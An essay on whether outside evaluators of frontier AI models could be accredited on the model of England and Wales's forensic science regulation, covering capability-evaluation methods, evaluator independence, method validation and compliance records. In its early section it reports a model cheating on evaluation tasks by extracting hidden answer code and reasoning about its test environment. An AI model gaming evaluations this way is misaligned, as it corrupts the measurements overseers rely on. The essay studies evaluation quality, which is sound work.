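# Accrediting third-party AI evaluators on the model of forensic laboratory regulation

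## What accreditation is and what AI evaluators do

Accreditation is formal recognition by an authoritative body that an organisation is competent to do specified tests. Medical and food laboratories hold it, and in England and Wales a statutory regulator, the Forensic Science Regulator, uses it to control the quality of scientific evidence in the criminal courts. Companies that build the most capable AI models now ask outside organisations to test whether a model could, for example, carry out a cyberattack or help someone make a biological weapon, and they publish findings when they release the model. No settled scheme establishes which organisations are competent to do this testing. One option is to copy the forensic regime.

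When a company reports that an outside evaluator found its new model lacks some dangerous capability, the public needs a reason to believe it. In June 2026 METR (2026), a nonprofit that studies whether AI developers are on track to lose control of their systems, examined OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol. It concluded that the model did not reach the "Critical" threshold for self-improvement, the highest level of risk in OpenAI's own safety framework. But METR could not get a reliable result from its main measurement, the "time horizon", which is the length of software task, timed by how long a skilled person needs, that a model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The time horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours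 if those attempts were discarded, and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. METR considered none of these figures robust, so it relied instead on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities.

METR had also signed a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result, but OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion that depended on non-public information, and METR warned readers not to treat the exercise as "robust formal oversight". Earlier the same month, METR (2026) had judged Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 "likely unable" to fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, although METR had not found the upper limit of the model's ability with the 38 hard software tasks it set.

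Both findings may well be right, and METR was open about their weaknesses, but a reader who accepts them is relying on METR's judgement and reputation. Someone who orders a blood test does not need to know the laboratory's reputation, because another body has already examined its competence.

### How a dangerous-capability evaluation works

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that could cause severe harm. The evaluator starts with a threat, such as someone using a model to break into a company's network and take it over, and then builds a task to represent it. The simplest cyber tasks are capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model has to find a weakness in a target system and retrieve a hidden piece of text, the flag. These challenges test skills one at a time, but a real attack chains many of them together, so the UK government's AI Security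 Institute (AISI) built a simulated corporate network called "The Last Ones". Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates a human would need 20 hours to complete.

The next step is elicitation, the use of prompts, tools and further training to bring out the best performance a model is capable of. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes how the institute gave that Anthropic model access to the network, directed it to attack, and let it use up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text in which a model reads and writes. Working with the outside evaluator Irregular, AISI found that recent models can make productive use of token budgets 10 to 50 times larger in cyber tasks, so a test with an ordinary cap may understate what a model can do. If a model refuses a request, the evaluator learns something about its refusal training but very little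 about its underlying ability, so evaluators often ask for a version with the safeguards removed.

A model can behave differently each time, so the evaluator runs the task repeatedly and scores every run. Mythos Preview took over the whole network in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps; the next best model averaged 16. This task is fairly easy to score because each step either succeeds or fails. In biology, a raw score means little without a human comparison. In *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report*, the biosecurity group SecureBio (2026) compared the OpenAI model's score of about 61% on a virology test with an expert baseline of 21.6%.

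Someone then has to compare the result with a threshold. AI companies set their own thresholds in safety frameworks that tie levels of capability to precautions. OpenAI placed GPT-5.6 below its Critical level for cybersecurity because in testing the models could not carry out autonomous, end-to-end attacks against hardened targets. The outside evaluator may have no part in this comparison. When METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5, it noted that its work was not meant to verify compliance with any specific threshold in Anthropic's policies. Readers can easily miss this when an evaluator's name appears near a company's statement that a model is below a threshold.

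The last step is the report, which is often part of the model's "system card", the document in which a company describes its testing. OpenAI gave AISI and Apollo Research, another evaluator, their own sections in the GPT-5.6 card. A good report includes the limits of its tests. In April 2026, AISI pointed out that its simulated network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so it could not say for sure whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended target. By December, two OpenAI models with their safeguards disabled had taken over a harder network on every completed run, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). That network had stronger security and no deliberately planted way in.

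Reports can also leave out important evidence for reasons outside the evaluator's control. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR had unusually deep access and could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

An error at any of these steps can lead an evaluator to report wrongly that a model cannot do something. The task may be a poor stand-in for the threat, the budget may be too small, or the evaluator may mistake the model's refusals for inability. A reader could not detect such an error from the published sentence alone.

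### Who does the testing

METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, according to its *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*, though companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic give it free access to their models. It has also tested some models, including the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen, without their developers' involvement. Apollo Research specialises in testing whether models try to subvert the controls on them. SecureBio covers biological misuse. It received access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October 2026, sent preliminary findings four days later and delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the public release. During the evaluation, it found that an early version, with OpenAI's separate biology filters switched off, refused only 2.1% of requests for help evading DNA-order screening. OpenAI then supplied a version that refused all such requests.

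Some outside organisations now work as embedded evaluators, with staff inside an AI company who have close to the same access as its employees. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six spending four months at OpenAI, with the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work.

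Commercial firms also work in this field. Irregular sells security testing of AI models, Goodfire is an interpretability company, and cybersecurity audit firms are entering the market. Demand is likely to rise because six companies have voluntarily promised the White House that they will hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, as Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. Desai (2026) objects in *Schellman CEO* that the agreement does not define who is qualified to do the assessments. Desai's firm, Schellman, sells accredited AI assurance and stands to gain from a stricter definition.

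Governments run their own institutes. AISI's American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and the two sometimes work together. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports their joint test of a Chinese model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) credits the two institutes with finding safety problems before release that developers then fixed.

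People in the field call most of these organisations "third-party evaluators", meaning that they are outside the AI company. Groves, Winecoff and Bogen (2025), in *Going pro?*, a study of the AI assurance industry, use a stricter definition. They reserve "third party" for reviewers who have no contract with the organisation under review and call those who do "second party". By that definition, much of the work above is second-party, including METR's evaluation under a non-disclosure agreement, though Groves and colleagues concede that the line is often blurred in practice.

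### The chain of trust

Conformity assessment means checking that a product, service or organisation meets stated requirements. An accreditation body assesses laboratories against a published standard, and the accredited laboratories do the testing. Customers rely on the accreditation because they cannot judge the laboratory's methods themselves. In Britain the accreditation body is the United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS), which the government appointed. Accreditation bodies themselves undergo peer evaluation (UKAS, 2020).

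Parts of this chain already exist for AI. SecureBio's full report on GPT-6.2 Astra includes a review of the work against AEF-1, a standard for transparent independent assessments. This case had a standard, an evaluator and readers, but no accreditation body, and SecureBio itself published the review of its work.

Accreditation is a check on the bodies and people who assess and test. It is easily confused with certification, in which an assessing body states that a product, person or management system meets a standard. UKAS's *Accreditation vs Certification* describes the service's job as to "check the checkers", where "the checkers" are certification bodies.

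Accreditation is also narrow, covering only the activities on a laboratory's schedule, known as its scope of accreditation. In UKAS's example, a laboratory accredited to find COVID-19 antigens in saliva swabs is not automatically accredited to find other antigens in saliva, or COVID-19 antigens in other samples. Similarly, an AI evaluator's accreditation for running capture-the-flag challenges would be no evidence that it can judge a model's knowledge of virology, and perhaps none that it can run a 32-step network attack.

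Different accreditation standards cover different kinds of work, and Cofrac, the French accreditation body, publishes a list of them. ISO/IEC 17025 covers testing and calibration laboratories. An accredited laboratory has shown that it can carry out specified tests and get valid results. ISO/IEC 17020 covers inspection, in which a body examines something and judges whether it meets requirements, often relying more on professional judgement than testing does. Examining a crime scene, for example, is closer to inspection than to testing. Running a model through a simulated network and counting the steps looks like testing, but evaluators also do work that depends more on judgement. For its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR read the company's argument that a certain risk was very low, looked at supporting material that was not public, and concluded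 that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. A test procedure could not produce that finding, so a better fit might be inspection or ISO/IEC 17029, the standard on Cofrac's list for bodies that validate and verify claims.

ISO/IEC 42001 is a different kind of standard and the most likely to mislead. It sets requirements for an AI management system, which is the set of policies and procedures an organisation uses to govern its development or use of AI. A certification body can certify a company under this standard, and can itself seek accreditation under ISO/IEC 17021-1. In September 2025 UKAS was building that accreditation scheme, and a first group of seven certification bodies, including Schellman's, was close to completing the process. UKAS checks the certification body and the certification body checks the company's management system, but neither check requires anyone to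 have run a capability test or verified its result.

Likewise, UKAS has long warned customers that a laboratory's certificate under ISO 9001, the general standard for quality management, does not demonstrate the technical competence to produce valid and accurate results. UKAS (2022) extends this warning to every kind of organisation that provides conformity assessment. The warning predates the AI standard, but the same reasoning applies because both are standards for management systems. An AI company or evaluator could hold a genuine certificate under ISO/IEC 42001 and still publish a wrong finding about what a model can do.

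### Why digital forensics is the comparison

Digital forensics is the recovery and examination of data from phones, computers and other devices for use as evidence. Typically, an examiner connects a seized phone to a commercial extraction tool, copies the data it can access, and uses more software to turn the copy into messages, locations and times that a court can read. Phone makers keep changing their operating systems and tool vendors have to keep up, so a method that works now may miss or misread data within months. A juror is unlikely to notice such an error, and the result may help send someone to prison. In England and Wales, a statutory code centred on accreditation has governed this work since October 2023.

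AI evaluators are in much the same position. The software they use and the models they test both change within months, as the short life of AISI's simulated networks shows. Outsiders cannot easily repeat their evaluations because they lack the versions of the models without safeguards and, in some cases, the evidence. Wrongly judging a model safe could also contribute to severe harm.

The main difference is that a forensic laboratory reports on past events, such as whether a message was on a phone on a given day, while an evaluator reports on what a model could later do for people with other tools and more money. Forensic examiners do report absences, as when they find no trace of a file, but a phone's storage is finite and a second examiner can search the same copy again. An evaluator who reports that a model cannot take over a company network is making a claim about every prompt, tool and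 budget that nobody tried. Mythos Preview's performance was still improving when it reached AISI's limit of 100 million tokens, and AISI expected it to keep improving beyond that. A model, unlike a phone, can also react to being examined. METR observed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about the evaluation environment.

People who have thought about regulating evaluators disagree about how to do it. Some would have evaluators earn accreditation much as forensic laboratories do, by showing an independent assessor that their staff are competent and their methods fit for purpose. Sceptics expect this to decay into box-ticking, with evaluators focusing on paperwork while models change faster than the approved methods. Others would prioritise deeper access, open challenge of results and testing by government, arguing that competence is of little use to an evaluator who cannot see the evidence or publish it.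 These positions overlap. Brundage and colleagues make deep access to non-public information the core of their proposal, but they also want an accreditation programme for auditors and worry that auditing could become a "checkbox exercise". The 15 professionals and experts whom Groves and colleagues interviewed echoed calls for accreditation and certification, but disagreed about who should grant them.

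## What an accredited digital forensics laboratory has to do

The Forensic Science Regulator's *Code of Practice* (2025) sets the statutory rules for forensic work in England and Wales, and its second version has applied since 2 October 2025. It binds anyone who does the forensic work it lists for the criminal justice system, whether a commercial laboratory, a police unit or an officer who copies data off a phone. The Code calls a laboratory a "forensic unit", which can be a single person. For most digital work, a laboratory must validate its methods, keep evidence that its staff are competent, and have UKAS assess it. An AI evaluator regulated on this model would have some version of these duties.

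### Which work needs accreditation

The Code divides forensic work into forensic science activities, each with its own definition and exclusions. It applies to 36 of them. It also defines another 15 to which it does not yet apply, so that the people who do that work can prepare. The Code already applies to five of the eight digital activities, including cell site analysis, in which analysts infer where a phone was from the masts it used. It does not yet apply to speech analysis or the capture of network traffic.

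Work on phones and computers falls under "Data capture, processing and analysis from digital storage devices". This activity runs from screening a device before seizure, through copying and decoding its data, to giving an opinion on what its user did. To demonstrate compliance, a laboratory has to hold ISO/IEC 17025 accreditation with a schedule that lists both the Code and each sub-activity it performs.

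A person's job title doesn't affect whether their work counts as the activity. A detective can read messages that a laboratory has already extracted without carrying out the activity, provided the detective is competent with the approved viewing software and looks only at the content. If the detective starts interpreting the metadata, such as where a file was stored on the device, that work counts as the activity.

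Police can do basic work on CCTV footage without accreditation. An officer who exports video from a shop's recorder by the manufacturer's own method, trims it or takes a still from it may instead follow the National Police Chiefs' Council's Framework for Video Based Evidence. The force's "senior accountable individual", a person at chief officer or director level who answers for compliance, has to approve the methods, and the force has to keep records of its officers' competence, but it does not have to run a validation study. Comparing a face in the footage, estimating a car's speed from it or enhancing it beyond basic brightness and contrast counts as specialist video analysis and needs accreditation. The Forensic Science Regulator describes this arrangement for basic work as proportionate to the risks and can end it if those risks turn out to be poorly controlled.

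There is also an exception for kiosks, the locked-down terminals that front-line officers use to extract data. A laboratory accredited for one kiosk set-up may install duplicates elsewhere without adding them to its accreditation schedule. It must tell the Regulator, control every kiosk's configuration centrally, authorise the users and include each kiosk in its internal audits. Officers who use a duplicate kiosk must disclose in reports for court that it is not on the schedule.

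A method may also stay off the schedule if the laboratory as a whole uses it no more than once in any three-month period. The method must still be valid, and the laboratory must verify it again if more than a year has passed since its last use or if any component has changed.

### Validating a method

Method validation is documented testing that shows that a method is fit for its stated purpose and identifies its limits. In digital forensics, a method is the whole sequence of operations, including the software, the hardware and what the examiner does with them. A vendor's assurance that its software works therefore covers only part of what the laboratory has to show.

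The laboratory starts with user requirements, which are what investigators, prosecutors, courts and its own examiners need from the results. Each requirement should be a single testable statement, in plain language, of what the method will do, not how, and should be marked as essential or desirable. The laboratory then turns these requirements into a specification, which sets the configuration, any technical standards such as a limit of detection, and what the method can and cannot be used for.

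The laboratory next carries out a risk assessment, looking for ways the method could mislead the justice system. When copying a storage device, for example, a tool might alter the original data, return only some of it, or wrongly report that the device is unreadable. The Forensic Science Regulator suggests using failure modes and effects analysis, in which the assessor asks how each stage of the method could fail and whether anyone would notice before the failure did harm. If the laboratory adds a manual check to catch a failure, the validation has to test that check too. The laboratory then reviews its requirements and specification to make sure nothing essential has been left out.

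The laboratory must set its acceptance criteria before any experiment begins. Its validation plan lists the characteristics to study and the results that would count as a pass. Someone who knows the field but did not develop the method should sign off the plan. The Regulator treats most digital methods as measurement-based, even those that only extract data. For such methods, the relevant characteristics include how completely the method recovers the data present, the smallest quantity it can reliably detect, and whether other practitioners with different equipment get compatible results.

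The tests use simulated casework first, then real case material where possible and lawful. The laboratory knows the correct answer, or ground truth, for simulated material because it put the data there. For interpretive methods, such as handwriting comparison, the Code specifically calls for tests against representative ground truth, because these methods depend so much on the examiner's judgement.

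If the results miss a criterion, the method has failed, and the laboratory has to either abandon it or amend it and repeat as much of the study as the change affects. It may not adjust the method midway and carry on. It should consider whether reusing the same test material would tune the method to that material.

Someone who neither developed the method nor ran the validation then compares the results with the criteria. This person may work for the laboratory. The validation report has to be detailed enough for competent outsiders to repeat the tests, and the laboratory keeps it for 30 years after it last uses the method. A shorter statement of completion, ideally no more than two sides of A4, sets out the method's strengths, weaknesses and limitations in plain language. The defence may be able to obtain these documents in criminal proceedings. Commercial confidentiality does not override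 the duty to disclose, and a laboratory that refuses may be unable to use the method.

The last step is an implementation plan, which covers the operating procedure, staff training, monitoring, and any steps needed to add the method to the scope of accreditation. In digital forensics the plan must also cover bugs and patches, because a validation holds only for a particular configuration. The Regulator gives the example of a patch to one tool that causes a second tool, which works from the first one's output, to produce a plausible but wrong date. Because updates are frequent, the laboratory must continually assess the risk of each change, verify minor changes against the original validation, and revalidate when a change could affect results.

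### A worked example: messages on a phone

Suppose a laboratory wants to use a commercial tool to extract messages from one chat app on one model of phone. The numbers in this example are invented.

Investigators need every message that the phone's owner could still see in the app, with the right sender and time. They also want the tool to recover as many deleted messages as possible, but it must never report a message that did not exist. The specification fixes the phone model and the versions of the operating system, the app and the tool. The laboratory identifies failure to recover deleted messages as a serious risk in its risk assessment, because a court might take an empty result as proof that nobody sent a message.

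The laboratory first decides that the tool must recover at least 99% of live messages and at least 60% of deleted ones, with no false messages and no wrong senders or times. It then plants 250 messages on each of ten phones and keeps a log of them. It leaves 200 live on each phone and deletes the other 50, half of them 30 days before the extraction and half one day before.

| Planted messages (invented data) | Planted | Recovered | Rate | Criterion |
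|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live | 2,000 | 1,990 | 99.5% | At least 99% |
| Deleted, total | 500 | 340 | 68% | At least 60% |
| Deleted one day before extraction | 250 | 230 | 92% | None set |
| Deleted 30 days before extraction | 250 | 110 | 44% | None set |

The tool reports no false messages and gets every sender and time right, so the method passes. The ten live messages it missed were all voice notes. The statement of completion should warn that the tool can miss voice notes, and it can recommend that examiners check for them on the phone itself.

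The more important limitation is that the recovery rate for deleted messages falls steeply with time since deletion. The method recovers 68% overall but less than half of those deleted a month earlier. Suppose an examiner later uses it in a harassment case and finds no deleted threats. The Code requires reports to include the effect of uncertainty on the findings where relevant, so the examiner would have to write something like "In testing, this method failed to recover about a third of deleted messages, and more than half of those deleted 30 days earlier. The absence of a message from these results does not show that it was never on the phone."

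Even the 68% is uncertain. If the 500 deletions were independent trials, the 95% margin of error would be about four percentage points either way. But deleted messages on the same phone are likely to survive or disappear together, so with only ten phones the margin is probably wider. The test also provides no information about other phone models.

The laboratory also chose the 60% criterion itself. The Code's section on digital forensics sets no minimum recovery rate, so another laboratory could set its criterion at 40% and validate a much worse tool. If this laboratory had required 75%, the same results would have failed, and it could not simply have lowered the figure afterwards. A reader needs to know the criteria and the results, not only that the method is "validated", to tell these cases apart.

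### Adopting another laboratory's validation

A second laboratory that wants to use the same tool can review existing evidence that the method is fit for purpose instead of planting 2,500 messages again. The Forensic Science Regulator calls this verification. The evidence can come from another laboratory, a manufacturer or an independent tester, but widespread use of the tool is not enough.

The second laboratory still has to go through every step. It needs its own user requirements, an assessment of the risks in its own use of the method, and acceptance criteria set before it reviews the data. It then judges whether the first laboratory's study was adequate, reliable and relevant to those requirements. If its investigators often need messages deleted six months earlier, which the study doesn't cover, the laboratory must run further tests. It would also have to do so for a different operating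 system.

Finally, the laboratory has to show that the method works when its own staff use it. In the example, two of its examiners might each extract the data from a phone planted with a smaller set of messages. This smaller test could save a lot of work, but only if the first laboratory shares its data as well as its conclusion. The Regulator therefore encourages outside developers and testers to make both their procedures and their data available.

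### Staff, equipment and checking

A valid method can still produce wrong results if the person using it does not know how. The laboratory must therefore define competence for each role, assess people against that definition and decide how often to reassess them. It must record which tasks each person may perform, when it authorised them and when any authorisation lapsed. It must also record remedial action after substantive complaints, errors or criticism by a judge.

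The laboratory's main duty for equipment is to know exactly which software it is running. It records the versions on its critical systems, permits only specified ones, and checks periodically for unauthorised changes. It has to validate software that affects results as part of the method, but not ordinary office software, although someone has to check the calculations in any spreadsheet that isn't part of a validated process. The laboratory also has to keep its working environment secure by restricting access to exhibits and server rooms, using separate networks for forensic work, and keeping tested backups. Examiners may do some work at home if the laboratory has assessed and documented the controls.

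The Code distinguishes peer review from critical findings checks. A peer reviewer checks whether the work answered the client's question, followed the laboratory's procedures and supports the report's conclusions. A critical findings check applies to a result that significantly affects an expert's opinion, if nobody can repeat the test or another qualified person might reach a different view. The checker must work without seeing the examiner's answer if the finding rests on the examiner's experience or if this check is the only substantive control on it. If the two disagree, the laboratory records the disagreement, and it needs a procedure for raising unresolved disagreements in the report.

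Extracting data from a phone generally does not count as a critical finding, because it produces no opinion. A second examiner therefore does not have to repeat the extraction, and much of the protection against faulty extractions comes from validating the extraction method.

When work falls short of the Code or of the laboratory's own procedures, the laboratory has to find the root cause and establish whether the problem affects cases it has already reported. Such problems include a method that gives wrong results, a missing exhibit and criticism from a judge. If the problem could affect an investigation or a trial, attract adverse public comment or be against the public interest, the laboratory must also tell the Regulator. It has to report a confirmed quality failure at the earliest opportunity, without waiting for a long internal review. The laboratory may assess the risk itself, but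 only the Regulator decides whether the risk is serious enough for the powers in the 2021 Act to apply.

### Proficiency tests and UKAS assessment

In a proficiency test, several laboratories examine the same material and an organiser compares their results with a known or agreed answer. Each laboratory must find out which proficiency testing schemes exist for its activities and judge whether they resemble its everyday casework. It takes part using its own methods and procedures, and must treat an unsatisfactory result as nonconforming work and investigate it. The scheme has to allow the Regulator to learn which laboratories took part. Where no suitable scheme exists, the laboratory may use other means, such as reference materials or repeated tests. This exception could matter a great deal in a new field, where a regulator might have no proficiency tests to offer.

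UKAS assesses each aspect of the activity on a laboratory's schedule of accreditation at least once in a four-year cycle. The laboratory must audit each of its methods internally at least as often. It also signs a waiver that lets UKAS pass relevant information to the Regulator, so it cannot keep a bad assessment private. If losing accreditation means it no longer complies with the Code, it must report this promptly and identify every affected case, including completed cases where the same fault probably applied.

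UKAS does some of its checks by reviewing documents. Its *Forensic Science Regulator Code of Practice* (2025), a bulletin on the move from version 1 to version 2 of the code, gave laboratories until 21 July 2025 to return a template showing how they had dealt with certain key changes. UKAS planned to assess the completed templates in desktop reviews. This may be sensible for a code update, but it gives less assurance than watching an examiner extract data from a phone.

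### Declaring compliance or non-compliance

Every report meant to support a court case has to include a declaration of compliance or non-compliance. Oral reports and initial findings for investigators are exempt. Under the ordinary accreditation route, the practitioner declares compliance with the Code, compliance with its rules for new or infrequently used methods outside the accreditation schedule, or non-compliance.

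Compliance is binary, as the Forensic Science Regulator's *Declarations of compliance and non-compliance with the code of practice* (2024) explains. A practitioner who meets the Code for nine sub-activities in a report and misses it for a tenth must declare non-compliance. The detail goes into an annex, for which the guidance supplies a model table. For each non-compliant activity, the practitioner answers yes or no to five questions:

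- Are the practitioners competent?
- Has someone validated the method?
- Is the method documented?
- Has someone tested the equipment and software and shown them to be fit for purpose?
- Is the working environment suitable?

Each "no" needs an explanation of why the court can still rely on the result. In one of the guidance's examples, a practitioner who has estimated a vehicle's speed from video answers "yes" for competence, documentation and environment, but "no" for validation and equipment. The practitioner may not soften the "no" answers by writing that the laboratory is "working towards accreditation".

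In the invented phone example, if the laboratory had completed its study but UKAS had not yet added phone extraction to its schedule, its examiners would have to declare non-compliance, but could answer "yes" to all five questions. A laboratory that had bought the tool last week and tested nothing would make the same declaration, so the court would have to read the annex to tell the two apart. The court would also have to take the first laboratory's answers partly on trust because, as the Forensic Science Regulator notes, the accreditation body has not reviewed the validation behind such a "yes".

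A declaration of non-compliance does not in itself keep the evidence out of court, and the annex is there so the court can weigh that evidence. But the Regulator warns that repeated declarations are not a long-term alternative to meeting the Code and do not protect a laboratory from enforcement.

### The Regulator's powers

The Regulator's enforcement powers come from the *Forensic Science Regulator Act 2021*. Under section 5, the Regulator may investigate when there is reason to believe that someone may be carrying on an activity covered by the Code in a way that creates a "substantial risk" of adversely affecting an investigation or of impeding or prejudicing the course of justice. The Regulator interprets this as a risk that is "more than theoretical or remote". The Regulator may also require the laboratory to provide copies of documents and other information. If the laboratory refuses,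 the Regulator can seek an injunction or issue a compliance notice. An investigation is not an adverse finding, and practitioners do not have to mention it in their reports unless the Regulator tells them to.

To issue a compliance notice under section 6 of the 2021 Act, the Regulator must believe that the substantial risk exists; having reason to believe that it may exist is not enough. The Regulator can use a notice to order a laboratory to take specified steps by a deadline, and to ban it from an activity until the Regulator is satisfied that it has taken a required step or no longer needs to. The notice must include reasons and explain the right to appeal to the First-tier Tribunal under section 8. The Regulator can also ask a court for an injunction.

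The legal test for using either power is the risk to investigations and trials, so a breach of the Code is not enough by itself. The Regulator may still take a breach into account when deciding whether to serve a notice and what to put in it. Under this test, an unaccredited laboratory that does careful work and declares its non-compliance could continue for some time without receiving a notice. The Regulator could also immediately serve a notice on an accredited laboratory with a dangerous fault.

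A laboratory that receives a notice has to disclose it in its reports, where defence lawyers can use it to challenge the evidence. It must keep disclosing the notice until the Regulator issues a completion certificate. The laboratory can apply for a certificate at any time, and under section 7 of the 2021 Act the Regulator has 14 days to respond.

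## The UK regulator's history and its compliance record

England and Wales have had a Forensic Science Regulator since 2007, but the post had no legal powers until 2022 and gained the last of them in October 2023. Most digital forensic work still does not comply with the Regulator's Code. In the year to July 2025, organisations reported that about 33% of casework on phones, computers and other storage devices was compliant, compared with over 99% for human DNA analysis. The same Regulator oversaw both, so something else must explain the gap. The gap matters for AI evaluators because their work is much closer to digital forensics than to DNA analysis.

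### Standards without legal force

In 2005 the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee criticised the lack of any agreed protocol for validating scientific techniques before courts admitted them. In response, the government proposed a regulator and created the post in 2007 under the Royal Prerogative, which lets ministers act without a statute. The Regulator could publish standards but had no direct power to enforce them, as Tully (2018) pointed out in *Annual Report November 2016* while holding the post.

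The Forensic Science Service, a state-owned company, at first did much of the laboratory work for the police. The government closed it in 2012, leaving the work to private companies and police forces' own laboratories. Forces now chose outside suppliers partly on price, and they did much of the work on phones and computers themselves. Quality therefore depended more on published standards. In 2011 the Regulator had announced that digital forensics laboratories must hold accreditation by 2015, but the deadline slipped to October 2017.

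Without legal powers, the Regulator relied on police forces and courts to give suppliers a reason to become accredited. Forces could refuse to buy from unaccredited suppliers, and courts could question unaccredited evidence more closely, but neither did so reliably. Tully found that forces had awarded contracts to cheap digital forensics companies without properly checking whether they would meet the accreditation deadline, and many of those companies missed it. This left companies that had paid for accreditation at a price disadvantage. Criminal courts already had rules for scrutinising expert evidence, but Tully saw little sign that they applied them consistently.

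Defence experts had even less reason to seek accreditation. Legal aid pays for much of their work, and by 2017 its rates for forensic science had fallen to between 38% and 73% of their levels before October 2011, depending on the discipline, even before adjusting for inflation. Solicitors did not have to ask the experts they hired for any quality assurance.

### The missed deadline of October 2017

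In 2016 the Commons committee insisted that there "must be no failure to meet the Regulator's deadlines". By October 2017, 12 of the about 46 legal entities in law enforcement that needed accreditation for digital forensics had obtained a total of 17 grants.

Even the accredited organisations had usually covered only part of their work. According to Tully, 12 entities held accreditation for copying hard drives and similar devices, but only three for extracting and analysing the data on them. Six held it for mobile phones and two for processing and enhancing CCTV. Four of the 20 to 30 companies known to offer digital forensics to the criminal justice system held accreditation. Many of the smallest firms had made no progress and did not plan to start until the Regulator gained statutory powers. This was a reasonable commercial decision for a sole trader, since accreditation cost money and nobody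 could penalise a firm for going without it.

The deadline had some effect. In the 18 months before Tully's report, the number of forces with any digital accreditation rose from one to 16. Tully called this impressive but "far from what is required".

The same report contains some of the best evidence for having outsiders check laboratories. In the year from October 2016, UKAS made 23 visits to assess forensic organisations of all kinds against the Regulator's codes, the voluntary forerunners of today's statutory Code. It raised more than 700 findings of nonconformity, or about 30 per visit. Some concerned the format of validation records, but others were more serious, such as shared computer log-ins, missing data back-ups and unlocked rooms. The Regulator had published these standards in 2011, so laboratories had had years to comply. Tully concluded that many would continue to fall short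 without a formal and detailed external assessment. The count doesn't show how many of the 700 problems could have changed a result in court, but it is a warning about relying on organisations to assess themselves against a standard, as SecureBio did with its report on GPT-6.2 Astra.

Tully also said some police leaders had learned little. Many of the same faults recurred as each new discipline came up for assessment. In some forces, the same senior officer had signed to acknowledge a problem in one discipline and later did so for an identical problem in another.

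### From voluntary codes to a statutory one

Successive governments agreed that the Regulator needed legal powers but did not provide them. The Commons committee recommended them in 2011, and the government promised to keep the matter under review. The committee recommended them again in 2013 and asked for action by March 2014. The government launched a consultation, reported in 2015 that support was very high, and promised in its 2016 forensic science strategy to develop proposals. In November 2017 a minister said that legislation would come "as soon as the parliamentary timetable allows".

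Parliament passed the Forensic Science Regulator Act in April 2021. The regulator gained the power to investigate in July 2022 and the power to issue compliance notices on 2 October 2023, the day its Code of Practice came into force. The policing minister, Diana Johnson, told MPs that the Code was the first statutory code of its kind in the world (Hansard, *Draft Forensic Science Regulator Draft Code of Practice 2025 (Version 2)*, 2025).

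Organisations already accredited to the voluntary codes had to show UKAS how they met the new code. Of the 52 that qualified for the transition, 45 completed it in time, according to the Forensic Science Regulator's *Annual Report 25 July 2023* (2025), which covers the year to July 2024. UKAS removed the old codes from the other seven organisations' schedules without adding the new one. The move to version 2 of the code in October 2025 went more smoothly. The Regulator's *Newsletter Number 7* (2025) reports that 60 of 63 organisations made the move after a desktop review.

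These numbers cover only organisations already in the system. To find out how much forensic work complied overall, the Regulator also had to ask those outside it.

### What the compliance surveys found

The Regulator's main source of information is a survey that organisations fill in about themselves. The Forensic Science Regulator's *Annual Report 25 July 2024* (2026) describes the latest survey, which covered work done between July 2024 and July 2025 under version 1 of the Code. The Regulator enrolled 136 organisations on a new online platform, and 80 of them responded. Staff then estimated a compliance level for each forensic science activity, giving more weight to organisations that handled more cases.

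| Activity | 2023 | 2025 | Organisations reporting it in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data from storage devices | 19% | 33% | 57 |
| CCTV recovery and processing | 22% | 59% | 33 |
| Specialist video | 2% | 19% | 43 |
| Technical audio | 9% | 2% | 21 |
| Crime-scene examination | 43% | 40% | 51 |
| Human DNA analysis | Over 90% | 99.99% | 5 |

The percentages measure compliance with the Code, which for most of these activities requires accreditation. They do not measure accuracy.

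The figures for 2023 and 2025 are also not strictly comparable. For storage devices, the 2023 figure of 19% covered a single task, recovering data from a device with an off-the-shelf tool, while the 2025 survey asked about every sub-activity. The Regulator also ran a smaller survey for the year to July 2024, which gave 37% for the same task. The rise from 19% to 37% is therefore the fairest available sign of progress, and the apparent fall to 33% in 2025 may result from the change in method.

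The 33% figure is also uncertain, partly because some organisations counted cases and others counted devices. The wording of the new platform's question also meant that an organisation falling short in one sub-activity, such as analysis, would report non-compliance for the whole activity, making compliance look lower than it was. But 56 of the 136 enrolled organisations did not respond, and if those with poor records were less likely to answer, that would make compliance look higher than it was. The Forensic Science Regulator calls the figures "indicative", and it would be a mistake to read much into a change of a few percentage points.

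Some of the larger changes are no more reliable. Compliance for specialist video appears to have risen from 2% to 19%, but the Regulator again relied on a single sub-activity in 2023. The rise was smaller among organisations that recover footage from a video recorder removed from its CCTV system, where the proportion reporting compliance went from 8% in 2023 to 18% in 2024. Compliance for examining human biological material rose from 35% in 2023 to 99.6% in 2025, which the Regulator attributes largely to organisations learning how to report it. Compliance for explosives analysis fell from the highest band to the lowest, based on a small number of cases.

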